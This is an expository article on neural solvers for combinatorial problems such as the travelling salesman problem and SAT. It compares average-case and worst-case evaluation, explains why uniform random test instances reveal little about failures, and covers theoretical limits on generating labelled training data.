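# Learned solvers for combinatorial optimisation: performance outside the training distribution and in the worst case

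## Learned solvers and the two ways of judging them

Combinatorial optimisation is the study of how to choose the best option from a finite but usually enormous set, such as the possible orders in which a van can visit its addresses. Comparing every option works only for tiny cases, because even a round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion possible routes. Computer scientists have spent decades designing algorithms that search such sets efficiently, and some now train neural networks to do it. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) traces the idea back to 1985, when Hopfield and Tank applied a neural network to small round-trip problems. Most early networks started from scratch on every case, whereas recent ones learn from a large collection of cases and then solve new ones.

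A natural way to judge a learned solver is by its average performance on new cases like those it was trained on. Algorithm theorists usually ask how bad its answer can get on any possible case. A solver can do very well on average and still give terrible answers in some cases.

### Four problems and what makes them hard

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest tour that visits every city exactly once and returns to its start. Most research on neural networks for the TSP treats the cities as points in the plane and measures straight-line distances between them. An instance is one case of a problem, for example one list of cities with their coordinates.

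Capacitated vehicle routing replaces the salesman with a fleet of vehicles that leave from a depot. Each customer has a demand, each vehicle has a limited capacity, and the aim is to serve every customer at the lowest total travel cost. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, write the capacity limit as $\sum_i d_i y_i^k \le C$ for every vehicle $k$, where $d_i$ is the demand of customer $i$, $C$ is the capacity, and $y_i^k$ equals 1 if vehicle $k$ serves customer $i$ and 0 otherwise. With a single vehicle of unlimited capacity, the problem becomes the TSP.

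A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest set of a graph's nodes in which no two share an edge. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula, such as "(x or not y) and (y or z)", can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Unlike the other three problems, SAT has no objective to optimise, so a solver's answer is either right or wrong.

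All four are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which one can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. "Is there a tour shorter than 500 km?" is in NP because anyone given such a tour can add up its length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So either all four have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Nearly all experts believe none does, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in the conjecture at 96%.

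The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger belief, held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each clause, needs time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it. OpenAI found a similar algorithm at about the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice.

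NP-hardness is a property of all of a problem's instances taken together, so it doesn't determine how long any particular one will take to solve. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about.

### How neural solvers work

Given enough time, an exact solver returns an optimal solution and proves it optimal. A heuristic returns a solution without such a proof. A learned solver is any solver whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from machine learning. The term includes language models that write optimisation code. A neural solver is a learned solver in which a trained network produces or guides the solution directly.

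Many neural solvers build a solution one choice at a time. In the solver of Kool and colleagues, an encoder first turns the coordinates of each city into a list of 128 numbers. Three layers of attention, an operation that mixes information from all the cities into each city's list, then update these numbers. Next a decoder takes in a summary of the whole map, the first city of the tour and the most recent one, and computes a score for every city. It sets the scores of visited cities to minus infinity, converts the remaining scores into probabilities, picks a city and repeats. The probability of a complete tour $\pi$ on instance $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

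$$p(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1})$$

The solver can choose the most likely city at each step (greedy decoding) or sample many tours and keep the shortest. Blocking visited cities ensures that the tour is valid, but not that it is short. Because the solver cannot undo a choice, a poor early choice can make later ones worse.

Other networks score all the edges, or all the nodes, in one pass. For edges, this produces a heatmap, which gives each edge a number estimating how likely it is to belong to a good tour. The highest-scoring edges need not form a tour, since three of them may meet at one city or a few may close a small loop, so a decoding step has to construct a valid tour from the scores. A simple decoder goes through the edges from the highest score down and skips any that would cause either problem. For independent set, the decoder takes the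 highest-scoring node, deletes its neighbours and repeats with the remaining nodes. Diffusion models produce the scores gradually. They are trained to remove random noise that has been added to good solutions. On a new instance, they start from pure noise and remove it over several passes, after which decoding proceeds as before.

A learned solver's results depend on both its network and its decoding procedure. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of large and irregular instances, compared the diffusion solver DIFUSCO with the same procedure minus its network. This left only 2-opt, a simple routine that removes two edges of a tour and reconnects the pieces whenever this shortens it. On the easier TSP instances, 2-opt alone had a gap of 20.09% and DIFUSCO had a gap of 4.19%, so the network clearly helped. The best hand-designed heuristic, LKH-3, had a gap of 0.03%. The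 network's share of the result shrinks when the decoding uses a stronger search. *SoftDist* (2024), a critique that Ba and colleagues discuss, questioned whether pipelines with an elaborate tree search need a learned heatmap, and *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports evidence that the search dominates in such pipelines.

A network can also improve an existing solution. Some networks choose which two edges a 2-opt move should exchange. Others destroy and repair, removing a batch of customers from the routes and reinserting them in better places. These methods find better solutions when they run for longer. When Ba and colleagues tested the solver LEHD on random 100-city instances, building each tour once took 27 seconds for the whole test set and left a gap of 0.576%. A thousand rounds of rebuilding parts of the tours reduced the gap to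 0.002% but took 2.36 hours.

The last kind of network sits inside an exact solver. Many exact solvers use branch and bound. They split a problem in two by fixing a decision (this depot opens, or it stays closed), compute a bound on the best cost each half could contain, and discard any half whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. Which decision the solver splits on can change the running time enormously, and a network can learn to choose it. *The Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Competition (ML4CO)* (2022) set tasks of this sort, in which contestants replaced heuristic components of an existing solver to find better solutions, produce tighter proofs of near-optimality, or configure the solver well.

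### What the training requires

Supervised training needs instances paired with good solutions to imitate. Another solver must supply those solutions, which takes a lot of computation for large instances, and the network is unlikely to surpass that solver. Reinforcement learning needs only instances and a way to score a solution. Kool and colleagues had their network sample a tour, then compared its length with that of the tour that the best earlier version of the network built greedily on the same instance. The update made the sampled tour's choices more likely if that tour was shorter and less likely if it was longer.

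Because no instance had to be solved in advance, a generator could produce new random ones throughout training. The standard run had 100 rounds, each with 2,500 batches of 512 instances, for a total of 128 million instances. No company has records of that many delivery days to train on. Reinforcement learning's ability to train without solved instances is therefore also a reason why so many solvers have been trained only on randomly generated ones.

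### Gaps and ratios

Let $c$ be the cost of a solution and $c^*$ the optimal cost. The optimality gap is the excess divided by the optimum, and the primal gap is the excess divided by the larger of the two costs:

$$g = \frac{c - c^*}{c^*}, \qquad p = \frac{c - c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

For a feasible solution, $p = g/(1+g)$ and $g = p/(1-p)$. A primal gap of 10% therefore means a cost of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ times the reference. The two measures are nearly equal for small gaps but differ widely for large ones.

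| Cost divided by optimal cost | Optimality gap | Primal gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1.11 | 11% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 900% | 90% |

For large instances nobody knows the optimum, so $c^*$ is the best cost anyone has found. The reported gap can then be smaller than the true one. If the reference tour is 1% longer than the optimal one, a reported gap of 5% means a true gap of about 6%.

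The approximation ratio is the largest value of $c/c^*$ over all instances, so it describes an algorithm rather than a single run. An algorithm with ratio 1.5 never has an optimality gap above 50%. Researchers in approximation theory prove such ratios, or prove that none can exist.

Average gaps also depend on how a study counts the instances on which a solver fails outright. Feng and colleagues give an infeasible or missing solution a primal gap of 100%. LEHD averaged 77% on their hard TSP instances, but that includes failures, such as the largest instance, with ten million cities, for which LEHD produced no tour within the hour allowed. The 77% therefore can't be converted into tours 335% too long. Ba and colleagues leave failures out of the average and count them separately. In their benchmark tests on the TSP, the solver BQ averaged 14.02% and the crude rule of always going to the nearest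 unvisited city averaged 25.88%, but BQ's average covers only 164 of the 228 instances, while the crude rule's covers all of them.

### Average case and worst case

Write $g_A(s)$ for the optimality gap of solver $A$ on instance $s$. The two standards are then

$$\text{expected gap} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[g_A(s)\big], \qquad \text{worst-case gap} = \max_{s \in S_n} g_A(s)$$

where $D$ is a probability distribution over instances and $S_n$ is the set of all instances of size $n$. Researchers estimate the first by drawing test instances from $D$ and averaging. *Solve routing problems with a residual edge-graph attention neural network* (2021) does exactly this, and reports 0.06% for random tours of 20 cities and 3.67% for 100. No such sample can settle the second. The largest gap in it shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

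Suppose a solver has a gap of 1% on 99 instances and 100% on the hundredth. Its average gap is $(99 \times 1 + 100)/100 = 1.99\%$, so it ranks above a solver with a gap of 2% on every instance, even though it once returned a route twice as long as necessary. The average does limit how common such failures can be. Because gaps are never negative, a mean of 1.99% implies that at most 1.99% of instances have a gap of 100% or more, but this limit holds only for instances from $D$.

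Training follows the first standard too. Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning*, formulate learning as the search for network weights $w$ that minimise expected cost. Since the true distribution is unknown, the training procedure minimises an average over $n$ training instances instead. Leaving aside random costs, this is

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i, \pi_w(x_i)\big)$$

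where $\pi_w(x_i)$ is the solution the network gives for instance $x_i$. Each kind of instance counts in proportion to how often it turns up. One that has a probability of one in a million and a gap of 1,000% adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the expected gap, so training has almost no reason to correct it.

There is still a good case for judging solvers by their average performance. Kool and colleagues imagine a scientist planning a walk around the posters at a conference. Complexity theory is about the worst case, but organisers tend to lay posters out regularly, and the scientist only wants an algorithm that works for that sort of layout. In industry, as Schiffer and colleagues point out, an airline assigns aircraft to the same flights every day while the loads vary, and a method that starts from scratch each day makes no use of what could be learned from earlier days. Thyssens,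 Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, tested something close to this. They drew training and test instances from one fixed large map, and the performance gap between neural solvers and specialised heuristics narrowed.

So specialisation can help when future instances come from the same source as past ones, but the user has to know that they do. A delivery firm that expands into a second city has changed the distribution $D$, perhaps without anyone there realising it. A worst-case guarantee holds whether or not the user knows where the instances come from, but it may greatly understate how well the solver does on the instances the firm actually meets.

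### Silent failure and slow failure

Bad instances affect solvers in different ways. Suppose the shortest route is 100 km long and a neural solver returns one of 130 km. The driver can't tell from the solver's list of addresses that a shorter route exists. Hand-written heuristics have the same problem.

An exact solver that runs to completion cannot make this mistake, but on its bad instances it runs for days. If the user stops it early, it still provides the best route it has found and a lower bound on the length of any route. If that route is 130 km and the bound is 95 km, the route is at most 37% longer than the best one. Such a bound is a certificate, meaning evidence that one can check quickly.

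The same contrast holds for SAT. A solver that answers "satisfiable" can provide an assignment, which anyone can check by substituting the values into the formula. A network that only predicts "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing to check, whereas an exact solver can prove that answer, though the proof may be very long.

The effect of a bad prediction therefore depends on what the network does inside the solver. If it only chooses where branch and bound splits next, a bad prediction slows the search but the final answer stays correct. If it also discards parts of the search without a valid bound, the solver becomes a heuristic, and its output again doesn't show when the answer is wrong. Even an exact solver may finish too late to be useful. A dispatcher whose vans leave at eight can't wait until noon for the optimal route, and must use whatever route the solver has found by eight, together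 with its bound.

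## Why uniformly random instances reveal little about failure

Researchers test most neural routing solvers by averaging the solver's gap over many random maps, in which each city is placed independently and uniformly at random in a square of side 1. For vehicle routing, as Thyssens and colleagues describe, each customer also has a random whole-number demand, typically between 1 and 9 or 10, and the vehicle capacity is fixed. The maps tend to be small. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* that most papers on neural TSP solvers had reported results only for random instances of up to 100 cities. Developers of traditional solvers generally test on instances from a range of applications, with up to tens of thousands of cities.

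For graph problems, the counterpart is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each possible edge appears with the same probability, independently of the others. Random instances of both kinds are very easy to generate, and any laboratory can reproduce them.

### Large random maps are nearly alike

In 1959 Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved that the optimal tour has almost the same length on all large uniform maps of the same size. Let $L_n$ be the length of the optimal tour through $n$ independent, uniformly random cities in a square of area $A$. Then, with probability 1,

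$$\frac{L_n}{\sqrt{nA}} \to \beta \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Nobody knows its exact value. Dong and Cao (2026), in *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant*, proved that it lies between 0.6421 and 0.8810, and numerical studies put it at about 0.7124. The optimal tour through 10,000 random cities is therefore about 71 times as long as the side of the square.

In *Comparability*, a set of lecture slides on testing algorithms, David Johnson sketches where the square root comes from. The distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A tour makes $n$ hops of roughly that size, so its length is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Cities near the edge of the square lack neighbours on one side, which adds a roughly constant amount to the tour, significant for 100 cities but almost negligible for a million.

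Many researchers used to take $0.765\sqrt{n}$, from a 1977 estimate, as a stand-in for the optimal tour length. This is 7% above the modern value, so on very large instances a tour 7% too long would have looked optimal.

Later results show how closely individual maps cluster around the typical length. Talagrand, in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that some constant $K$ satisfies

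$$P\big(|L_n - M_n| \ge t\big) \le K e^{-t^2/K}$$

for every number of cities $n$ and every $t \ge 0$, where $M_n$ is the median optimal length in the unit square. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$. The typical deviation therefore stays below a fixed length however many cities there are, while the tour itself keeps growing. Going from 100 cities to 10,000 makes the tour about ten times longer, so the same deviation is only a tenth as large in relative terms. The deviation does not shrink to nothing in absolute terms, because Rhee proved a lower bound of the same order, as *A general method for lower bounds on fluctuations of random variables* (2017) recounts.

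A rough argument explains the fixed spread. Moving one city usually changes the optimal tour's length by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the typical distance between neighbouring cities. The cities are independent, so their effects partly cancel, and the length varies by about $\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$. The hard part of the proof concerns isolated cities, which can add much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the length. Talagrand gives these cities extra weight and shows that they are too rare to invalidate the bound.

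Instances drawn from a fixed non-uniform distribution also have nearly equal optimal tour lengths. Arlotto and Steele (2013), in *Beardwood-Halton-Hammersley Theorem for Stationary Ergodic Sequences*, recall that the 1959 theorem covers independent cities with any density $f$ on a bounded region, and that $L_n/\sqrt{n}$ converges to $\beta\int\sqrt{f(x)}\,dx$. If a generator always puts 80% of the cities in the same dense centre, its maps differ from uniform ones, but their optimal lengths are still nearly equal to one another. Kannan (2008), in *Two new Probability inequalities and Concentration Results*, proved similarly tight concentration even when some districts receive far more cities than they would on a uniform map.

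Arlotto and Steele constructed a sequence of cities in which each city is uniformly distributed on its own, but dependence between the cities keeps $L_n/\sqrt{n}$ from converging. At some sizes the cities look independent, while at others so many of them come in very close pairs that the shortest route through $n$ cities is little longer than one through $n/2$. The locations of real customers who live in the same apartment block are dependent in a similar way.

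None of these theorems is about a solver's gap, which could vary more than the optimal length does. But if a solver picks each city mainly based on the cities nearby, its gap should be stable too. A uniform map of 10,000 cities contains hundreds of neighbourhoods with the same statistics, and the solver's tour is slightly longer than necessary in each. Its gap on a single map is therefore already an average over many small tests, and testing it on another thousand maps mostly repeats the same measurement.

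Running times vary widely even between random maps whose optimal tours have similar lengths. Johnson's slides include results from 10,000 runs of Concorde, an exact TSP solver, on random maps of 1,000 cities. The fastest run took 7.1 seconds and the slowest took 38.3 hours.

### An algorithm that exploits uniform cities

In 1977 Richard Karp used the regularity of random maps to design a fast algorithm for them. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, presents a version with these steps:

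1. Cut the unit square into $n/\ln n$ equal cells, so that each contains $\ln n$ cities on average.
2. Find the optimal tour of the cities in each cell by dynamic programming, which takes on the order of $k^2 2^k$ steps for $k$ cities. If a cell has more than $6\log_2 n$ cities, use an arbitrary tour there.
3. Choose one city from each non-empty cell and connect these cities by sweeping back and forth along the rows.
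4. Merge all these tours into one, skipping any city that the tour has already visited.

With a million cities there are about 72,000 cells with about 14 cities each, which a computer can handle easily.

The proof compares each cell's tour with the part of the overall optimal tour that lies inside that cell. Roughgarden shows that the cell's tour is longer by at most $6\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, or one and a half times the cell's perimeter, however often the optimal tour crosses the boundary. Over all the cells this adds up to

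$$\frac{n}{\ln n}\cdot 6\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}} = 6\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}$$

and the sweep in step 3 adds another multiple of $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$. Since the optimal tour has length about $0.7124\sqrt{n}$, the optimality gap is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{\ln n}$. It tends to zero as the maps grow.

The bound on the optimality gap of Karp's construction shrinks very slowly as the number of cities $n$ grows. The sum over the cells alone is $8.4/\sqrt{\ln n}$ times the optimal length, which allows a gap of 227% for a million cities. The bound is crude and the real gap is smaller, but the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular size. *The Traveling Salesman and Related Stochastic Problems* lists this among the construction's limitations, along with its restriction to uniformly distributed cities.

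Suppose that all million cities lie in one cell, as they might if the square is a map of a country and every customer lives in the same town. Step 2 then returns an arbitrary tour, so the algorithm is useless on this map even though it is nearly perfect on large uniform ones. A version that solved the crowded cell exactly would return a good tour but take exponential time. Tests on large uniform maps would almost never reveal either failure, because the probability that any cell is overcrowded tends to zero as the maps grow.

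Roughgarden notes that cutting at the median city, instead of at fixed lines, makes Karp's method more robust, and that this idea led to later algorithms with guarantees for every set of points in the plane. Anyone who reads step 2 can see that the original method relies on even density. A neural network trained on uniform maps may rely on it just as heavily, but nobody can tell that from its weights.

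### Random graphs on which most algorithms score alike

Tests on random graphs with independent edges may not even separate good algorithms from bad ones. Roughgarden's clearest example is the problem of splitting a graph's $n$ nodes into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. There are $(n/2)^2$ pairs of nodes with one node in each half, so if each edge is present with probability 1/2, about $n^2/8$ edges cross between the halves. In a large random graph, this is true of every equal split, with a percentage difference that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Even an algorithm that looks for the split with the most crossing edges would get an almost perfect score.

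The same random graphs are a poor test for independent set for a different reason. Their largest independent set has about $2\log_2 n$ nodes, and a simple greedy algorithm finds one with about $\log_2 n$. Roughgarden, who states this for the mirror-image problem of finding a set of nodes that are all connected to one another, knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that reliably does better. On sparse random graphs, mathematicians have proved that a large family of local algorithms cannot get beyond about half the optimum. A clever fast method and a simple one may therefore get much the same score, which gives little indication of which would do better on a real network.

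### How little of the instance space a sample covers

The number of random instances in a test can be large and still cover very little. The chance that 100 uniform cities all fall in one given quarter of the square is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{100} = 4^{-100} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

The standard training run of Kool and colleagues used 128 million instances. The chance that any of them had all 100 customers in the north-east quarter of the map is about $8 \times 10^{-53}$. Yet a firm whose customers all live in that part of its region would face such an instance every day.

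The firm could fix this problem by enlarging the map until the cities fill the square again, but that doesn't help if the customers live in two towns at opposite corners. If each town covers a sixteenth of the square, the chance that 100 cities placed uniformly at random all fall within the two towns is $8^{-100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-91}$.

Much milder imbalances are rare too. A given quarter of the square contains 25 of the 100 cities on average, and 50 or more on only about one map in 15 million. A test set of 10,000 maps would almost certainly include no such map, and the whole training run of 128 million would include eight or nine. These probabilities are small because the cities are placed independently, and they don't measure how often such maps occur in practice.

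### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a researcher defines a failure as a gap above 10%, measured against a strong reference solver, and finds none in $N$ independent tests. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

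For $N = 10{,}000$ the bound is 0.03%, so a company that solves 1,000 instances a day could still see about two failures a week. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. Many test sets are much smaller. The test sets of Thyssens and colleagues have 128 instances each, so even a perfect record on one of them would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.3%.

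The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the tests. If 1% of a company's instances are two-town maps and the solver fails on all of them, its failure rate in use is at least 1%, which is more than 30 times the bound from 10,000 uniform tests with no failures. More uniform tests would tighten the bound without changing that failure rate.

By the same calculation, with 95% confidence, at most $3/N$ of the instances from the test distribution have a gap larger than the worst one observed in $N$ tests. If the worst gap in 10,000 tests is 8%, then at most 0.03% of such instances should exceed 8%, but we don't know by how much.

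Because a mean can hide rare but very bad results, it should come with tail quantiles, such as the gap that only one instance in 100 or one in 1,000 exceeds. In Concorde's case, the 38.3-hour run alone adds almost 14 seconds to the mean running time of the 10,000 runs, nearly twice the running time of the fastest one. A user who has to plan for delays needs the quantiles, but they are only as reliable as the sample behind them. In 10,000 tests, only ten instances lie beyond the one-in-1,000 quantile and only one lies beyond the one-in-10,000 quantile.

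### Old warnings and hard random instances

Researchers who test algorithms worried about random instances long before neural solvers became popular. In *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, Johnson (2001) told experimenters to choose test instances that can support general conclusions. One of his pet peeves was concentrating on unstructured random instances, which "may actively mislead us as to the difficulty of the problem" (quoted in *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026). Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei add that Hooker and McGeoch also treated the choice of test problems as central in their writing on experiments.

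Johnson's example was the asymmetric TSP, in which travelling from A to B can cost more than travelling from B to A. A common test sets each cost to an independent random whole number from a fixed range. Such instances become easy as the number of cities grows. With 10,000 cities and costs from 1 to 1,000, each city has about ten outgoing routes of cost 1, so a tour can consist almost entirely of these routes. Good results on such instances are weak evidence of how a solver will perform on road networks, where the low-cost roads out of a city all lead to places near one another.

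Uniform points in the plane are a less extreme case. In his slides, Johnson classes random cost tables and random 3-SAT formulas as unstructured but uniform points as structured, because straight-line distances force some geographical consistency. He still wanted researchers to check results on uniform points against real instances. The DIMACS TSP Challenge, which he describes, did this in comparing many TSP programs. Its test set included uniform maps of up to ten million cities, clustered maps, random cost tables and 34 instances with 1,000 to 85,900 cities from TSPLIB, a public library. A neural solver tested only on uniform maps of 100 cities has been tested on a small part of that range.

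Random instances are not always easy, though. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program chooses three variables for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. What matters most is the number of clauses per variable. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

satisfying assignments. This average drops below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable, so well beyond that point almost no large formula is satisfiable. The actual threshold, where large formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never, is lower, at about 4.27. The average overstates the chances because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

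Random formulas far below the satisfiability threshold have many solutions, and far above it a solver reaches contradictions sooner. The classic finding, which later work has partly questioned, is that the hardest formulas lie near the threshold, at about 850 clauses for 200 variables. Researchers can therefore generate difficult random formulas at will, and solving them is an achievement for a SAT solver. But these formulas are all difficult in much the same way. A formula that describes a computer chip has repeated parts and long chains of implications that random clauses almost never form, so success on one kind of formula is weak evidence about the other.

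### When a random test is fair

Thyssens and colleagues defend testing a solver on the distribution it trained on. They argue that no solver can be expected to do well on every kind of instance of an NP-hard problem, so a learned solver should be judged mainly by how well it fits its training distribution. Doing well on other distributions matters in practice, but a network of fixed size has to give something up for it. Roughgarden likewise considers a specific distribution a good basis for predicting performance when there is plenty of recent, representative data about the inputs. If a machine does receive independent, uniformly random points, a uniform test is the right one, and the $3/N$ bound applies to the inputs it receives.

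This is a good reason to test a solver on the distribution it will meet. It gives little support for testing on customers placed uniformly at random in a square, because hardly any delivery firm has customers scattered so independently and evenly. Thyssens and colleagues themselves call the usual way of generating instances misaligned with real-world conditions, which is why they used a fixed map whose customers recur.

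A firm can also test a solver on its own past orders, though these provide far fewer instances than a random generator could. If the solver handles a year of daily routes without failure, the bound on its failure rate is $3/365$, or 0.8%, which still allows about three bad days a year. This bound assumes that the days are independent and that next year's orders resemble last year's. It is much looser than the 0.03% from 10,000 random maps, but it applies to the routes that the firm's vans will drive.

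## How generated training data leaves out the hard cases

Supervised training needs solved instances, which take especially long to produce for yes-or-no questions such as satisfiability, because the general way to get a reliable answer to use as a label is to run an exact solver. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, timed the exact solver CaDiCaL on random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold. Producing one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula took 9 milliseconds at 100 variables and about 4 seconds at 250. They extrapolate to roughly a day at 500 variables and 300,000 years at 1,000.

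To avoid running a solver on every training instance, some practitioners choose the answer first and write an instance to fit it. Others solve a small set of instances and enlarge it by modifying each one in ways that cannot change its answer (data augmentation). Both methods are fast, but Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that, under a standard assumption, every fast method of producing labelled instances of an NP-hard problem leaves some instances out.

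### Writing an instance around its answer

To make a satisfiable formula, a program can pick a true-or-false value for every variable, then write random clauses and keep only the ones those values satisfy. This method, called planting a solution, can produce every satisfiable formula, but not equally often. A formula with 1,000 satisfying assignments is 1,000 times as likely as one of the same size with a single assignment, because the program could have started from any of the 1,000.

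Unsatisfiable formulas are harder to make, because no single assignment can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Gal and colleagues' generator picks three variables and writes all eight clauses over them, one for each way of negating some, all or none of the three. Every assignment violates exactly one of these clauses, so the formula stays unsatisfiable when the generator adds other clauses to reach the right size.

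The label is certainly correct, but a short program could classify all of this data perfectly by searching for three variables whose eight possible clauses are all present. This search does not help on ordinary random formulas, because the chance that one with 200 variables and 850 clauses contains such a set is below $10^{-26}$.

A network trained on 10,000 of these generated formulas classified 64.0% of a solver-labelled test set correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Training on planted formulas generated without regard to the test set's statistics left accuracy near chance. Gal and colleagues warn that a network may learn the quirks of the generator instead of what makes a formula hard. Adding 40,000 generated formulas to a benchmark's own training set did raise the share of clauses that the network's assignments satisfied, from 94.2% to 95.1%.

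Generators that imitate industrial formulas can produce formulas that are much easier to solve than the originals. *HardCore Generation* (2024) compared four of these generators on unsatisfiable formulas from circuit design. With two of the four, exact solvers needed about 0% of the time they took on the original formulas. A single added clause can cause this if it completes a small contradiction, because the solver can then stop without working through the large contradiction that made the original hard. The paper's own generator looks for small contradictions and breaks them by adding a variable to one of their clauses. Its formulas took 176% of the original time.

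### The sampler theorem

Yehuda and colleagues define a sampler as a randomised algorithm that takes a size $n$ and outputs an instance of that size with its correct label. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if, for every sufficiently large size, it outputs every instance of that size with nonzero probability. A program that generates random formulas without determining whether they are satisfiable is not a sampler in this sense.

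The proof uses the class coNP, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. NP is the corresponding class for "yes" answers. A satisfying assignment is short evidence that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Most complexity theorists believe that none exists, and hence that NP ≠ coNP. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP.

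The argument then goes as follows:

1. An efficient sampler flips at most a polynomial number of coins. Let $r$ be the list of results on a run that outputs instance $x$ with the label "no".
2. Anyone who has $r$ can rerun the sampler with the same coin flips and confirm that it outputs $x$ and "no". Since the sampler never mislabels an instance, $r$ is short evidence that the answer is "no". The same works for "yes".
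3. On the instances that the sampler can output, both answers therefore have short evidence. Classifying these instances is a task in both NP and coNP.
4. If the sampler were complete, every "no" instance of the problem would have such evidence. Every problem in NP translates into any NP-hard problem, so every problem in NP would have it too, and NP would equal coNP.
5. So if NP ≠ coNP, no efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem is complete. By the same reasoning, classifying the instances it does output is not NP-hard.

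The theorem requires only that the evidence $r$ exists, so the person or network solving $x$ need not know it. The theorem also applies to augmentation, because a fixed set of solved instances can be treated as a list stored inside the sampler.

For SAT, planting can produce every satisfiable formula, so the instances that an efficient sampler must miss are unsatisfiable, including some with no short proof of unsatisfiability. A particular sampler may miss far more. The eight-clause generator, for example, misses every unsatisfiable formula that lacks its telltale set.

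The theorem doesn't estimate how many instances are missing, and it concerns what happens as instances grow. At small sizes, a laboratory can label every instance with an exact solver. A problem that is not NP-hard can also still be difficult. For example, a program can multiply two large primes to generate a question about whether the smaller one ends in 3. The answer is available from the primes, but nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that would let an ordinary computer find it from the product. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains that all of cryptography depends on some problems in NP being hard on typical generated instances. The theorem therefore rules out full coverage, but it leaves open whether a given training set is trivial or very difficult.

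### An extreme case, and a doubt about it

Yehuda and colleagues also state that for one NP-hard problem, every efficient sampler produces data whose labels can nearly all be predicted from a superficial feature. They start from a set of strings, $L_1$, that efficient programs almost never generate. Each input to the problem is a 0 or a 1 followed by a string, and the answer is "yes" for a 1 followed by a string outside $L_1$ or a 0 followed by a string inside it. Because sampled strings almost never lie in $L_1$, the first bit predicts nearly every label, and a network that learned to read only this bit would pass any test from an efficient sampler. But when the first bit is 0, solving the problem requires deciding whether the rest of the input lies in $L_1$, which is supposed to be NP-hard.

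The first step of this construction is doubtful. The paper gives an argument that efficient programs rarely hit $L_1$, but no proof that $L_1$ is NP-hard. If $L_1$ were NP-hard, a fast translation would turn every satisfiable formula into a string in $L_1$. A program could then hit $L_1$ easily by generating satisfiable formulas through planting and translating them, unless the translation shrank almost all of them to very short strings. The main theorem doesn't depend on this result. The paper also suggests, without proof, that many NP-hard problems show milder versions of the effect.

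### A test on database queries

Yehuda and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation in practice by training networks on query containment, an NP-hard problem from database theory. The task is to decide whether a query $q$ returns every row that another query $p$ returns, on every database. For example, "customers in Paris" contains "customers in Paris who ordered in May". Each query in the experiment was a list of conditions on variables, and all the conditions had to hold.

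The researchers drew a seed set of query pairs from a distribution tuned so that $q$ contained $p$ about half the time, and labelled the pairs with a theorem prover. They then generated 99 more pairs from each seed pair through a chain of random rewrites that preserved the label. Five networks, each trained on 15 million pairs, averaged 94.2% on 500,000 new pairs made the same way from fresh seeds.

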